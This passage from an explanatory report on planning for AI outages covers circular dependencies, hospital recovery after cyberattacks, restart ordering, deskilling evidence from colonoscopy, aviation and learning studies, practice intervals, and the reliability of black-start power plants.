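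Engineers call this a circular dependency. It is easy to miss because the two sides keep each other running for years, and it only matters once both have stopped. The N-1 test would not reveal it either, since planners remove one component while the rest of the grid is still working.

To find such loops, a planner can list everything each part needs to start, then what each of those things needs, and so on. If the chain returns to a part already on it, the planner has to add something that can start on its own. For Texas, FERC recommends storing gas away from the power plants and considering other sources of power, such as batteries. It also wants the gas and power industries to write a joint restart plan that reconnects essential gas equipment early.

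On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours because of a similar loop. Santosh Janardhan, the company's head of infrastructure, said that a maintenance command had accidentally disconnected its data centres from one another, and that a bug had stopped a checking tool from blocking the command. Facebook's address servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, then withdrew from the internet, as the company had designed them to do if they lost contact with the data centres.

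The engineers' repair work depended on the network that had failed. Their normal remote access and their separate emergency access were both down, and many of their diagnostic tools relied on the missing address servers. Facebook sent people to the data centres, where security measures meant to keep out intruders slowed them down. The company had rehearsed losing a whole data centre or region, but never the network between them.

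Even after repairing the network, the engineers could not switch everything on at once. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or crashed the software again. They restored services gradually, much as a grid operator reconnects customers in blocks.

### Using AI to repair AI

Engineers who rely on AI to repair the systems that run it create the same kind of circular dependency. Suppose a bank's engineers use Anthropic's coding tool to maintain the software that connects the bank to Claude. The fault of May 6, 2026 affected both the coding tool and the interface that software would use, so the engineers would have lost their repair tool along with the system they needed to repair.

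The bank could miss this problem if it looks only at its average repair time. Suppose its engineers fix a typical fault in one hour with AI and in six hours without it. If most faults leave the coding tool working, the average will be close to one hour, but the standby has to last six hours when the tool fails too. A manager who planned the standby around the average would send the staff home hours too early.

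This problem is larger for an AI company that uses its own model to diagnose faults in its data centres, because all its customers have to wait for the repair. The company could keep a separate copy of the model on computers reserved for engineers, with its own network and logins. That copy would serve as the black-start unit, but a flaw in the model would affect it too. The company would still need written repair instructions and engineers who can follow them unaided.

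### Hospitals that worked on paper

The best evidence on long restarts comes from cyberattacks on hospitals. In every case the hospitals lost ordinary IT, such as records and laboratory systems, not AI.

On May 14, 2021, criminals encrypted much of the computer system of Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health care. The HSE switched off its systems to contain the attack, and staff turned to pen and paper. The Rotunda, a maternity hospital in Dublin, in effect had to set a minimum service level that day, and it cancelled most outpatient visits except for women at least 36 weeks pregnant.

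The attackers provided a decryption key after six days, but the HSE took until September 21, more than four months after the attack, to restore 1,075 of its 1,087 applications. The accounting firm PwC, which reviewed the response for the HSE, found no documented plan for recovering from a ransomware attack on that scale. PwC also could not tell how much data the HSE would have lost without the key, because the HSE copied its backups to offline tape only periodically.

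Ascension, a US hospital group, detected a cyberattack on May 8, 2024 and finished restoring its electronic patient records on June 14, so staff at some of its roughly 140 hospitals worked on paper for about five weeks. A nurse in Kansas told KFF Health News about nearly giving a baby the wrong dose of a narcotic because the paperwork was confusing.

The following month, an attack in London disabled Synnovis, a supplier that processed blood tests for several hospitals. This more closely resembles the loss of an outside AI provider than an attack on a hospital does. The two hospital trusts most affected postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 planned procedures. In 2025, King's College Hospital confirmed that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several factors in a patient's death.

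Without quick blood matching, the London hospitals used more type O blood, because doctors can give O negative to almost anyone. National stocks of type O ran low, and the blood service appealed for donors across England. A default that works well for one hospital on one day can use up a shared supply if many hospitals adopt it together or one group needs it for weeks.

*Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) measured the harm more systematically, using records from Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Patient numbers at attacked hospitals fell by 17 to 25 percent in the first week. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from roughly three in 100 to four in 100. This estimate is based on fairly few deaths, but it fits the individual cases.

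Losing an AI system alone should usually be less disruptive than these hospital outages. The hospitals lost the information doctors use to make decisions, while losing an AI triage tool would remove only its recommendations and leave the records in place. Attacks also take longer to recover from than accidents, because technicians have to check every machine for intruders. The cases are most relevant to failures that remove the AI and the records together, such as the loss of a shared cloud platform.

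### Writing the restart plan

A restart plan for a hospital should begin with whatever needs the least support. The table below gives one possible order, in which each row should work using only the rows above it.

| Order | What the hospital brings back | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Contact lists and a way to call people | Printed lists, radios or phones on a separate network |
| 2 | Current patients' medicines, allergies and appointments | Recent offline copies and a printer on emergency power |
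| 3 | Emergency logins | Accounts that work without the usual login service |
| 4 | Laboratory results and the main patient records | A clean network and working logins |
| 5 | Fixed rules for sorting patients | Current records, or a paper version of the rules |
| 6 | AI that drafts notes or letters | Records and a person who reads each draft |
| 7 | AI that sorts patients or recommends treatment | Complete records and a passed test |

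If the contact list in the first row is kept in the email system, nobody can use it when email is down to call in the people who repair it. The list should include the AI supplier's emergency number and the people who are allowed to declare an outage. A paper copy goes out of date within months, so someone has to be responsible for replacing it.

Offline patient records go out of date even faster. Some hospitals keep a computer on each ward that stores a recent copy of the medicines list and can print it without the network. A copy made every 15 minutes would miss 15 minutes of changes at most, but a nightly copy could miss a full day of them and still list a drug that a doctor had stopped because it was harming the patient.

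Emergency logins trade off some security, because an account that bypasses the normal checks attracts thieves. Hospitals can keep the passwords in a sealed envelope or a safe, trigger an alert whenever one is used, and change it afterwards. Facebook's engineers had strong physical security and no quick way past it, which protects better against intruders but slows recovery from an outage.

The order should also put preventing serious harm ahead of restoring what people notice most. In Spain, the nuclear plants had outside power for their essential equipment by 14:46, hours before most homes had electricity, because a reactor needs cooling even when it is shut down. A hospital might restore the system that checks drug doses before the one that books appointments, even if the booking outage draws far more complaints.

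### Checking the AI before relying on it again

AI comes last in the table, as small renewable generators did in Iberia, because staff cannot easily tell how it will behave when it returns. A supplier's notice that the service is running again shows only that it responds to requests. The supplier may have changed the model during the repair or restored an older version.

The hospital's own records may also be incomplete. If nurses spent three days writing on paper, the electronic record lacks three days of drugs and test results. An AI that reads it would make recommendations as if those drugs and results didn't exist, and its answers would look normal. Staff should enter the paper notes for current patients, starting with medicines and allergies, before the AI makes recommendations about them.

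The safest time to test the AI is while people are still doing its work. In the imaging department example, a fault raises the AI's error rate from 2 to 6 percent. The department could run the AI on the same scans as the radiologists, without showing them its answers, and accept it if it makes no more than four mistakes in 150 scans. An AI that was still wrong 6 percent of the time would pass about one time in 20, and one back at 2 percent would pass about four times in five.

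Four radiologists each reading eight scans an hour would finish 150 scans in under five hours, and they would be reading those scans anyway. If the department brought the AI back first and tested it afterwards, the same check would take one radiologist almost 19 hours of extra work. The radiologists make mistakes too, perhaps on 5 percent of scans, so a second reader would have to settle about ten disagreements.

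The department can then return to normal in stages, starting with routine daytime scans and keeping the standby in the building for the first night. If the AI fails the test, the staff are still in place and no patient has depended on it.

### Clearing the backlog

Any service can estimate its backlog with a short formula. If work arrives at rate a, the fallback handles it at rate b and the restored service handles it at rate c, an outage of length T leaves a queue that takes this long to clear:

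clearing time = T × (a - b) / (c - a)

The time needed to clear the backlog depends heavily on c - a, the spare capacity after the restart. Suppose a clinic working on paper during an outage sees two thirds of its usual patients, and afterwards can see 10 percent more than usual. The backlog from each day of outage then takes more than three days to clear, and the backlog from a 19-day outage takes about nine weeks. With 20 percent spare capacity, clearing it would take about half as long.

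This assumes that every postponed patient still needs an appointment and that nobody gets sicker while waiting. Some will go elsewhere, which shortens the queue, but others will need more treatment than they first did. The clinic should therefore sort the waiting patients again when the service returns instead of seeing them in their original order. The restart plan should also include separate staff hours for typing in the remaining paper notes, because the nurses who wrote them will be busy with the extra patients.

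## Whether people keep skills that AI has taken over

Any plan for working without AI depends on having enough staff who still know how to do the work. Experienced people may lose a skill they seldom use, newcomers may never learn it, and a service may have too few competent people. Refresher training helps only those who once had the skill, so an auditor has to find out which problem a service has.

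| Problem | What an auditor would find | Main remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experts have lost the skill | Long-serving staff do worse without AI than they used to | Regular unaided practice |
| Newcomers never learned it | Recent recruits do well with AI and badly without it | Teaching the skill before they rely on AI |
| Competent people are too few | Everyone passes the test, but together they cannot handle the work | More trained people, or a lower minimum service level |

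### Polish doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skills from using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so doctors remove them. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

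Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible growths on the screen. After introducing it, the centres performed examinations with or without AI depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

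The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. If the central estimate is right and AI was the cause, the doctors missed adenomas in about a fifth of the patients in whom they would previously have found one. However, the number of advanced adenomas per examination and the rate of cancers found did not change, though both were rare.

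The study had no comparison group of hospitals without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations of the kind studied, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Venet Osmani suggests that a heavier workload and tired doctors could have lowered detection. Detection rates also fell most at the two centres where they were initially highest, which would happen if those initial rates had been high partly by chance.

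The results on AI days are another reason for doubt. With the tool switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than without it a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant, but an increase would have been expected, because AI had raised detection by an average of about eight points in 20 randomised trials. A change in workload or patients would explain the result, because it would lower detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it. Their data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

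Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation for the fall, because the doctors still did nearly half of the examinations in the second period without AI. If AI did cause the fall, it probably changed how carefully they looked. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. An earlier eye-tracking experiment found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was marking growths for them.

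A hospital could probably correct a careless habit faster than it could retrain a doctor. But these doctors already worked without AI on many days, and that did not protect them, so a hospital that merely switches its AI off now and then may get little benefit.

### Later studies that found no loss

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. The closest thing to a replication came from Norway in June 2026 and found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo also worked on the Polish study.

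The Norwegian researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among the less experienced doctors while they used AI was statistically significant. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse at the end than at the start. Among the experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse.

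The null result for the experienced doctors is still compatible with a fall of about five percentage points, although the confidence interval excludes one as large as the Polish study's central estimate. These doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much, which would make them a poor test of what happens to people who do.

A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues is also reassuring. It covered three years and more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at one centre. According to *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial in *Endoscopy*, adenoma detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at it improved, while weaker ones stayed about the same. The research team included developers of the AI system.

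*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, notes that doctors working without AI found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate found with AI. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. The study did not assign patients at random, so the two groups may also have differed in ways that matching missed. Either way, a steady adenoma detection rate does not guarantee that a doctor is still finding the most dangerous growths.

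None of these studies measured how well people do on their first shift after AI suddenly disappears, which is what fallback planners most need to know. The Polish doctors alternated between working with and without AI. The Norwegian doctors each planned at least 100 examinations after giving up the tool, so a bad first week would barely affect the average. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone, which would help in a 19-day outage but do little in a three-hour one.

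### What happened to accountants and pilots

People who have had no chance to practise for years are at greater risk of losing their skills. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covered only one group, but it is a much closer match than the colonoscopy studies for a bank that has retired its manual process.

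Researchers have studied this problem for longer in aviation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

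Pilots who kept their minds on the flight while the automation was flying retained these thinking skills better. A hospital nurse would do the equivalent by forming an opinion about each patient before looking at the AI's ranking. The finding is tentative because the study had only 16 pilots, but experiments on learning with AI support it.

Pilots' hand-flying skills can fade too. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann had 126 randomly selected airline pilots land in a simulator by hand, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. The two groups also fly different aircraft and routes, so differences in practice may not explain the whole gap.

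The two aviation studies do not necessarily conflict. Casner and colleagues found that pilots' hand control was still mostly adequate, while Haslbeck and Hoermann measured small deviations that could appear long before a landing became unsafe. Decades of experience did not make up for a lack of recent practice, and this finding is more useful for writing a standby list. A bank should not assume that its longest-serving analyst is its best substitute for AI if that analyst has not screened a payment by hand for three years.

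### Which skills fade fastest

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 studies. Within a day of training, people had lost about 0.1 of a standard deviation, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. After more than a year without practice, they had lost 1.4 standard deviations. The average person would then score below about 92 percent of people who had just finished training, which is not the same as losing 92 percent of the skill.

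Physical tasks held up better than mental ones, and tasks judged on speed held up better than those judged on accuracy. But most of what AI takes over in hospitals and banks is mental work in which accuracy matters. Many of the studies involved people who had only just learned a task, often an artificial one, so the figures apply better to a newly trained standby than to an experienced doctor.

The aviation results suggest that staff in critical services will probably remember how to open a patient's record or fill in a paper form. They are more likely to lose the ability to keep track of the whole queue, decide what should come next, and notice when something is wrong. An auditor who watches staff complete one case at a time could miss all three losses.

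Some fading skills are not worth preserving. Tanner (2026), in *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, reports that the surgeon Nabil Chehade once worried that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery could not open the abdomen if something went wrong. Chehade says that 15 or 20 years later, they can handle many of those complications without doing so.

That history supports letting go of a skill when better tools handle the emergencies that once required it, but it does not cover emergencies in which those tools are missing. A hospital has to preserve the unaided skills that its minimum service level depends on, and can let the others fade.

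### Learning a job with AI always there

Experienced staff have skills to refresh, but a person who has always worked with AI may never have learned those skills, and may not realize it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers a task using a programming library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Both groups then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent, compared with 67 percent for the others, and had not finished the task significantly faster. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. That is the skill a developer would need most if the AI began to make mistakes.

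Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Developers who handed over the whole task finished fastest, in about 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39 percent on the quiz. Those who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and averaged 65 percent, almost as high as the group without AI. These subgroups were tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have scored well anyway. The quiz came straight after the task and most participants had at least seven years of coding experience, so the study shows how skilled people learn something new in an hour and doesn't show how beginners learn a profession.

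A larger experiment did assign the kind of help at random. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Students given an ordinary chatbot did 48 percent better on practice work but scored 17 percent lower on a later exam without AI. Another group used the same model, instructed to give hints instead of solutions. Their practice work improved by 127 percent, and their exam scores were not detectably worse than those of students who never had AI.

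Fan describes two more experiments in which people did worse after using AI. In trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 people, AI help lowered later performance without AI by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among those who had asked it for solutions. Barcaui gave 120 people a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and those who had freely used a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than the others.

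The contrary evidence is also good. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly chose which of 211 American undergraduates could use AI while spending up to 35 minutes learning a technical topic and writing an essay about it. On a test taken afterwards without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 standard deviations). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), and they wrote better essays without help.

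Most of these students had used AI to explain things. Only 9 percent of the AI users had it do the work for them, and the advantage their first essays had was gone a week later. The time limit may also have helped, because students could not use AI to finish early and leave. People at work often have an incentive to finish early.

These results conflict less than they seem to. People tend to learn when AI explains or gives hints and they still do the thinking, but not when it gives them the answer. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that people's progress was more closely related to how much independent reasoning they kept doing than to how often they asked for help. But only the mathematics trial randomly assigned hints or answers. In the other studies, people chose how to use the AI, so better learners may have chosen more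 effective ways to use it.

There is less evidence from real training. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a competitive programming site from 2018 to 2025. Practice patterns that suggested reliance on AI were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those who had made the teams for elite contests. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Both results are consistent with the idea that people benefit more from AI once they know the basics, but neither proves it.

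Norway's less experienced doctors had about 17 more months of experience in the last phase than in the first, but after adjustment for their patients they were no better at finding growths. They may already have reached the level at which trainees usually stop improving, or AI may have kept them from improving further. Without a group of trainees who never used AI, nobody can tell which. Measuring people before and after can reveal a skill they lost but not one they failed to gain, so these results don't show that newcomers are safe.

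For a critical service, the safest order is to teach newcomers to do a task without AI, test them, and only then give them AI for it. If that is impractical, the software can at least require people to enter their own answer before it displays the AI's. Both approaches take longer than letting newcomers use AI from the first day, and the delay counts against managers, who are judged by how much work gets done.

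### When too few people are left

A service can avoid both kinds of skill problem and still have too few people to run its fallback. If a bank goes from 12 payment analysts to six, it can review only about half as many payments by hand, even if all six are in perfect practice, and more drills would not increase that capacity.

Shortages of skilled people can take years to appear. A department might have 20 specialists, with one retiring and one finishing training every year. Training takes five years. AI makes the work easier, so managers stop taking trainees. The number of specialists stays at 20 for five years, because people already in training continue to qualify, and then falls by one a year. If managers start taking one trainee a year again when the number reaches 18, it still falls to 14 before the first of them qualifies, and stays there.

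Fan cites early studies that found declines in junior hiring at firms that adopt AI. Junior hires are the people who would staff a fallback in ten years, so the auditor should count trainees as well as current staff. The studies do not show that any particular hospital or bank will run short.

If a service already has too few people who can do the work without AI, it can train staff in related jobs to do part of it, or pay former staff to stay available and in practice. Everyone on standby has to keep practising, so a larger standby group needs more practice time. The service can also lower its minimum service level, if that would harm no one.

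### How long people can go without practice

Few experiments directly compare practice intervals, and none appears to involve staff who have to take over from an AI system. Resuscitation is a useful comparison because health workers seldom do it but have to do it well without notice. Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned health workers to practise on a manikin every one, three, six or twelve months. After a year, 58 percent of the monthly group performed excellently, compared with 26 percent of the three-month group, 21 percent of the six-month group and 15 percent of the yearly group. Many participants dropped out, so the exact figures are uncertain, but yearly practice was clearly much less effective than monthly practice.

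In the United States, an airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days to fly passengers, and those made in an approved simulator can count. Ninety days may not be the right interval for hospitals, and a pilot can meet the requirement without being good at flying by hand.

A service can work out its own interval from a decay curve. A simple one is:

P(t) = F + (P₀ - F) × e^(-t/τ)

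P₀ is a person's performance right after practice, and P(t) is their performance after time t without practice. F is the level their performance would eventually fall to, which is usually above zero because people rarely forget everything. The time constant τ (tau) is the time a person takes to lose about 63 percent of what they will eventually lose.

If the fallback needs a performance of at least M, the longest gap between practice sessions is:

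T = τ × ln((P₀ - F) / (M - F))

In the imaging department described earlier, radiologists who keep in practice read 10 scans an hour without AI, and together they have to cover 36 urgent scans. That is nine each for four radiologists, or 7.2 each for five. Suppose a radiologist who never practised would eventually read only five an hour. All the values of F and τ here are illustrative.

| Time constant (τ) | Longest gap with four radiologists | Longest gap with five |
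| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 1.3 months | 4.9 months |
| 12 months | 2.7 months | 9.9 months |
| 24 months | 5.4 months | 19.7 months |

Hiring one more radiologist more than triples the permissible gap, because each person then needs to read fewer scans an hour. Extra staff can therefore give a service some protection against skill decay, and extra practice can give it some protection against a staff shortage. The table covers only speed. A radiologist might keep reading nine scans an hour but miss more of what is on them, so accuracy needs its own curve, and the shorter of the two gaps should apply.

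The department can estimate τ by testing people after a break. If a radiologist's rate falls from 10 to 8.5 after three months, τ is 3 / ln(5 / 3.5), or about 8.4 months. The longest break that keeps the rate at nine or above is then about 1.9 months. The department has to guess F, but the guess hardly matters over such a short period. Setting F to zero instead of five still gives about 1.9 months.

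Differences between people matter more. If τ averages 12 months but is only six for some staff, an interval of 2.7 months will leave those people below the required rate half the time. The interval should suit the people who lose the skill fastest, or vary from person to person. The formula also assumes that each session fully restores people to P₀, which only a test can confirm.

### Practice that restores the skill

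Mori told Lenharo that deskilling has no established solution. The available methods come mostly from aviation and general research on learning, and nobody has tested whether they keep people ready for the loss of an AI system.

Sessions without AI are the most popular proposal. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend scheduling these sessions in routine work or simulation. They also want hospitals to record performance with and without AI separately. They think AI moves doctors' attention from one part of the job to another, which becomes unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the abilities it needs when the AI is missing or wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration set a precedent in 2013, when it urged airlines to let pilots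 fly by hand in suitable conditions.

The Polish doctors had plenty of sessions without AI, but they may have lacked feedback, because a doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually never finds out. Practice with recorded cases provides that feedback. A radiologist can read 30 old scans with known outcomes and see at once which findings they missed. The department can also include many rare and difficult cases, which might take years to come up in ordinary work.

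Simulators suit work that is difficult because of the situation as a whole. A recorded scan can test whether a radiologist recognises a bleed, but testing whether a nurse can run a crowded waiting room without the AI's ranking requires a simulated queue in which patients keep arriving and some get worse. The thinking skills needed to manage a whole situation are also the ones that the pilots in the 747 simulator were most likely to have lost.

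Rotation keeps skills in use without special sessions. A department can give one person on each shift a job that involves no AI, such as checking a sample of cases, and change that person every few days. With 20 staff and a change every week, each person would go about four and a half months between weeks of unaided work, which is too long for a skill with the 2.7-month limit in the table. The department would have to rotate faster or put two people on the job at once.

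After a long break, people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so refresher training is a reasonable choice for staff on a second or third line of standby, but it doesn't help anyone who has to start within minutes. Fan describes a trial in which 968 people practised empathic conversation while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation. A service could use AI in a similar way to train its fallback staff.

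Routine records are a poor way to check whether the training has worked. A hospital would need about 650 examinations before and another 650 after to detect a fall in one doctor's detection rate from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of catching the fall. The Polish doctors averaged 34 examinations each in the later period. A hospital can find out much sooner by testing doctors on recorded cases, because it can choose cases that all contain something to find.

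Skills tests also need to be supervised. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) examined results on an online mathematics platform after the release of ChatGPT. On the kinds of problem that AI could easily solve, students remembered less in supervised tests but scored higher in unsupervised ones. A hospital that let staff take a skills test unsupervised might see the same misleading improvement.

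### Whether patients should bear the cost of practice

If AI improves care, a doctor who practises without it may be giving today's patient worse treatment for the sake of a future one. This is a serious objection to practising without AI, and rough figures from the colonoscopy studies strengthen it.

Suppose AI helps a less experienced doctor find a growth in eight more patients out of every 100, roughly the difference in Norway. Suppose also that regular practice without AI prevents the six-point loss reported in Poland, and that the AI is unavailable 1 percent of the time. Out of 10,000 patients, about 100 would come during an outage, and practice would help the doctor find growths in six more of them. If the doctor practised on 5 percent of the other patients, about 500 people would be examined without AI, and the doctor would miss growths in about 40 more of them. On these assumptions,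 practising on patients would cause more than six times as many missed growths as it would prevent.

The calculation leaves out some benefits. A doctor with good unaided skills may catch the AI's mistakes every day, not just during outages. In emergency triage, losing the skill could stop the service, which is far worse than a slightly lower detection rate. Even so, the figures are a good reason to look first for ways to practice that put no patient at risk.

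Simulators and recorded cases meet that condition and should make up most of the practice. For work such as reading scans, a doctor can also give an unaided opinion on a real case before seeing the AI's answer, so the patient benefits from both. This takes more time, and people may try less hard if they know a computer will check their work. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment on breast X-rays in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. Some sessions should therefore have no AI check, and recorded cases are the safest way to run them.

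Some practice on real patients may still be necessary, because a simulator cannot reproduce everything about guiding a camera through a living person. The hospital can limit the harm by choosing low-risk patients, but they provide less practice. In the Polish study, doctors found an adenoma in about 15 percent of patients under 60 and 36 percent of older ones. A doctor would therefore need to examine more than twice as many younger patients as older ones to find the same number with adenomas.

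How much patients lose when a doctor works without AI also depends on the doctor's experience. Norway's experienced doctors found no more growths with AI than without it, so their patients would probably lose little from an unaided examination. The Polish researchers, replying to letters about their study, note that many observational studies have found no benefit from AI in colonoscopy, although several randomised trials have. Less experienced doctors need the practice more, but their patients also have more to lose. These doctors should start on simulators and then work without AI while a senior colleague watches the screen.

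The Polish centres could justify days without AI because examinations with and without it were both part of normal care. That argument will weaken wherever AI becomes the accepted standard. A hospital that still wants staff to practise on patients without AI should then tell those patients beforehand and let them choose an examination with AI instead.

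## Whether idle backups work when they are called on

Idle equipment can stop working without anyone noticing. This is a serious risk for black-start plants, which restart a dead grid without outside power, because grid operators rely on them but almost never need them. Many of these plants had trouble in the extreme cold of two recent winter storms.

### Black-start plants in two winter storms

In February 2021, a freeze in Texas disabled so many power plants that the grid came close to collapse. Early on February 15, its frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz for about four and a half minutes. According to FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), if it had stayed there for another four and a half minutes, the grid would have lost about 17,000 MW more generation and risked a complete blackout.

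The Texas operator had 28 black-start resources for that event. Near the worst moment, six were wholly or partly out of action, which removed 14 percent of total black-start capacity. Twenty-three of the 28 (82 percent) had an outage, a reduction in output or a failed start at some point during the event, which lasted from February 8 to 20.

The failures did not all happen at the same time, though *FERC-NERC Blackstart Report* (Clark, Chasanov and colleagues, 2024) says in shorthand that 82 percent of the resources "were unavailable". At the worst moment, a restart could still have drawn on 86 percent of the capacity, at least on paper. But the grid was still live, so the plants had outside power for their heaters and pumps. In a blackout they would have had to start without it, and more of them might have failed.

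In December 2022, another storm hit the eastern half of the United States. The federal *Inquiry into Bulk Power System Operations During December 2022 Winter Storm Elliott* (2023) reports that more than 150 black-start units, totalling 19,000 MW, had outages. Clark and colleagues count 155 units and 248 incidents, 23 percent of them failures to start. Calculating a failure rate would also require the number of black-start units that had no outages.

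The inquiry does give outage rates for power plants in general. In the area run by PJM, the grid operator for the mid-Atlantic states and part of the Midwest, 70.5 percent of units that had been idle for at least four weeks had an outage during the storm, compared with 45.5 percent of units that had run more recently. Idleness may not explain the whole gap, because plants that seldom run are often older. Still, the inquiry recommends running some plants before the cold arrives, so that operators discover failures while they can still act on them. A hospital could similarly run its fallback shortly before its AI supplier makes a major planned change.

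### Fuel, ice and parts that nobody uses

All 28 Texas resources used natural gas as their main fuel. Fuel problems affected 11 of them, freezing affected five, and three had both problems. Mechanical and electrical faults caused the most lost capacity (1,799 MW), followed by fuel problems (1,478 MW) and freezing (325 MW). These totals exceed the capacity of the whole fleet because they count a plant each time it failed.

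Plants that could burn oil as well as gas accounted for 1,134 MW of the fuel-related losses. A second fuel should have protected them, but some plants cannot use it when they most need it. FERC's 2023 study of Texas describes a black-start unit that can start on oil only after it has started on gas. Another needs power from a utility to start, although it can draw that power from more than one grid.

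NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025), a survey of owners of gas-fired black-start plants across the rest of the country, found the same weakness. About half of the plants had a second fuel, but few owners reported testing a start on it. Of 79 respondents, 42 percent lacked firm contracts for fuel or for its transport, so other customers would be served first in a shortage. Most owners had not checked whether a blackout would stop their suppliers from delivering more oil.

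Owners also overestimated how much cold their plants could withstand. FERC (2021) reported that 81 percent of freeze-related outages in the 2021 freeze, across all types of power plant, occurred at temperatures warmer than the plant's stated design limit. In the 2022 storm, after another year of warnings and advice, over 75 percent of freezing failures still occurred at temperatures warmer than the documented limit.

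Some parts of a power plant matter only during a black start, when the plant must restart without power from the grid. For example, a plant might have a small diesel engine that provides the power to start its main turbine. The plant can run all winter without that engine, so normal operation would never reveal a fault in it. NERC found that its cold-weather standard may not cover such parts. The standard also does not address what happens when a blackout cuts the power to a plant's freeze protection. However, one respondent said that cold should not affect a black start, because the winter plan would already be in effect.

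Substations have a similar weakness. Most of the batteries that run their controls are designed to last eight hours, while parts of Spain and Portugal were without power for up to 16 hours in 2025. A hospital should check its own fallback for the same kind of weak point, such as emergency logins, or a printer that staff use only when the patient records are down.

### Emergency generators that usually start

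Diesel generators at US nuclear plants have a much better record. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events at U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (Eide, Wierman and colleagues, 2007), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives their average failure rates. About 0.5 percent of attempts to start a generator failed. Another 0.3 percent failed when the generator took on its load or during its first hour, and after that the failure rate was about 0.08 percent an hour.

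At those rates, a generator has about a 2.6 percent chance of either failing to start or shutting down within a day. Over two weeks, the chance rises to about 24 percent if nobody can repair it. In a long emergency, then, a generator is more likely to fail while running than to fail to start. A fallback for AI could also start well and then fail on the third night, when the same few people are still running it.

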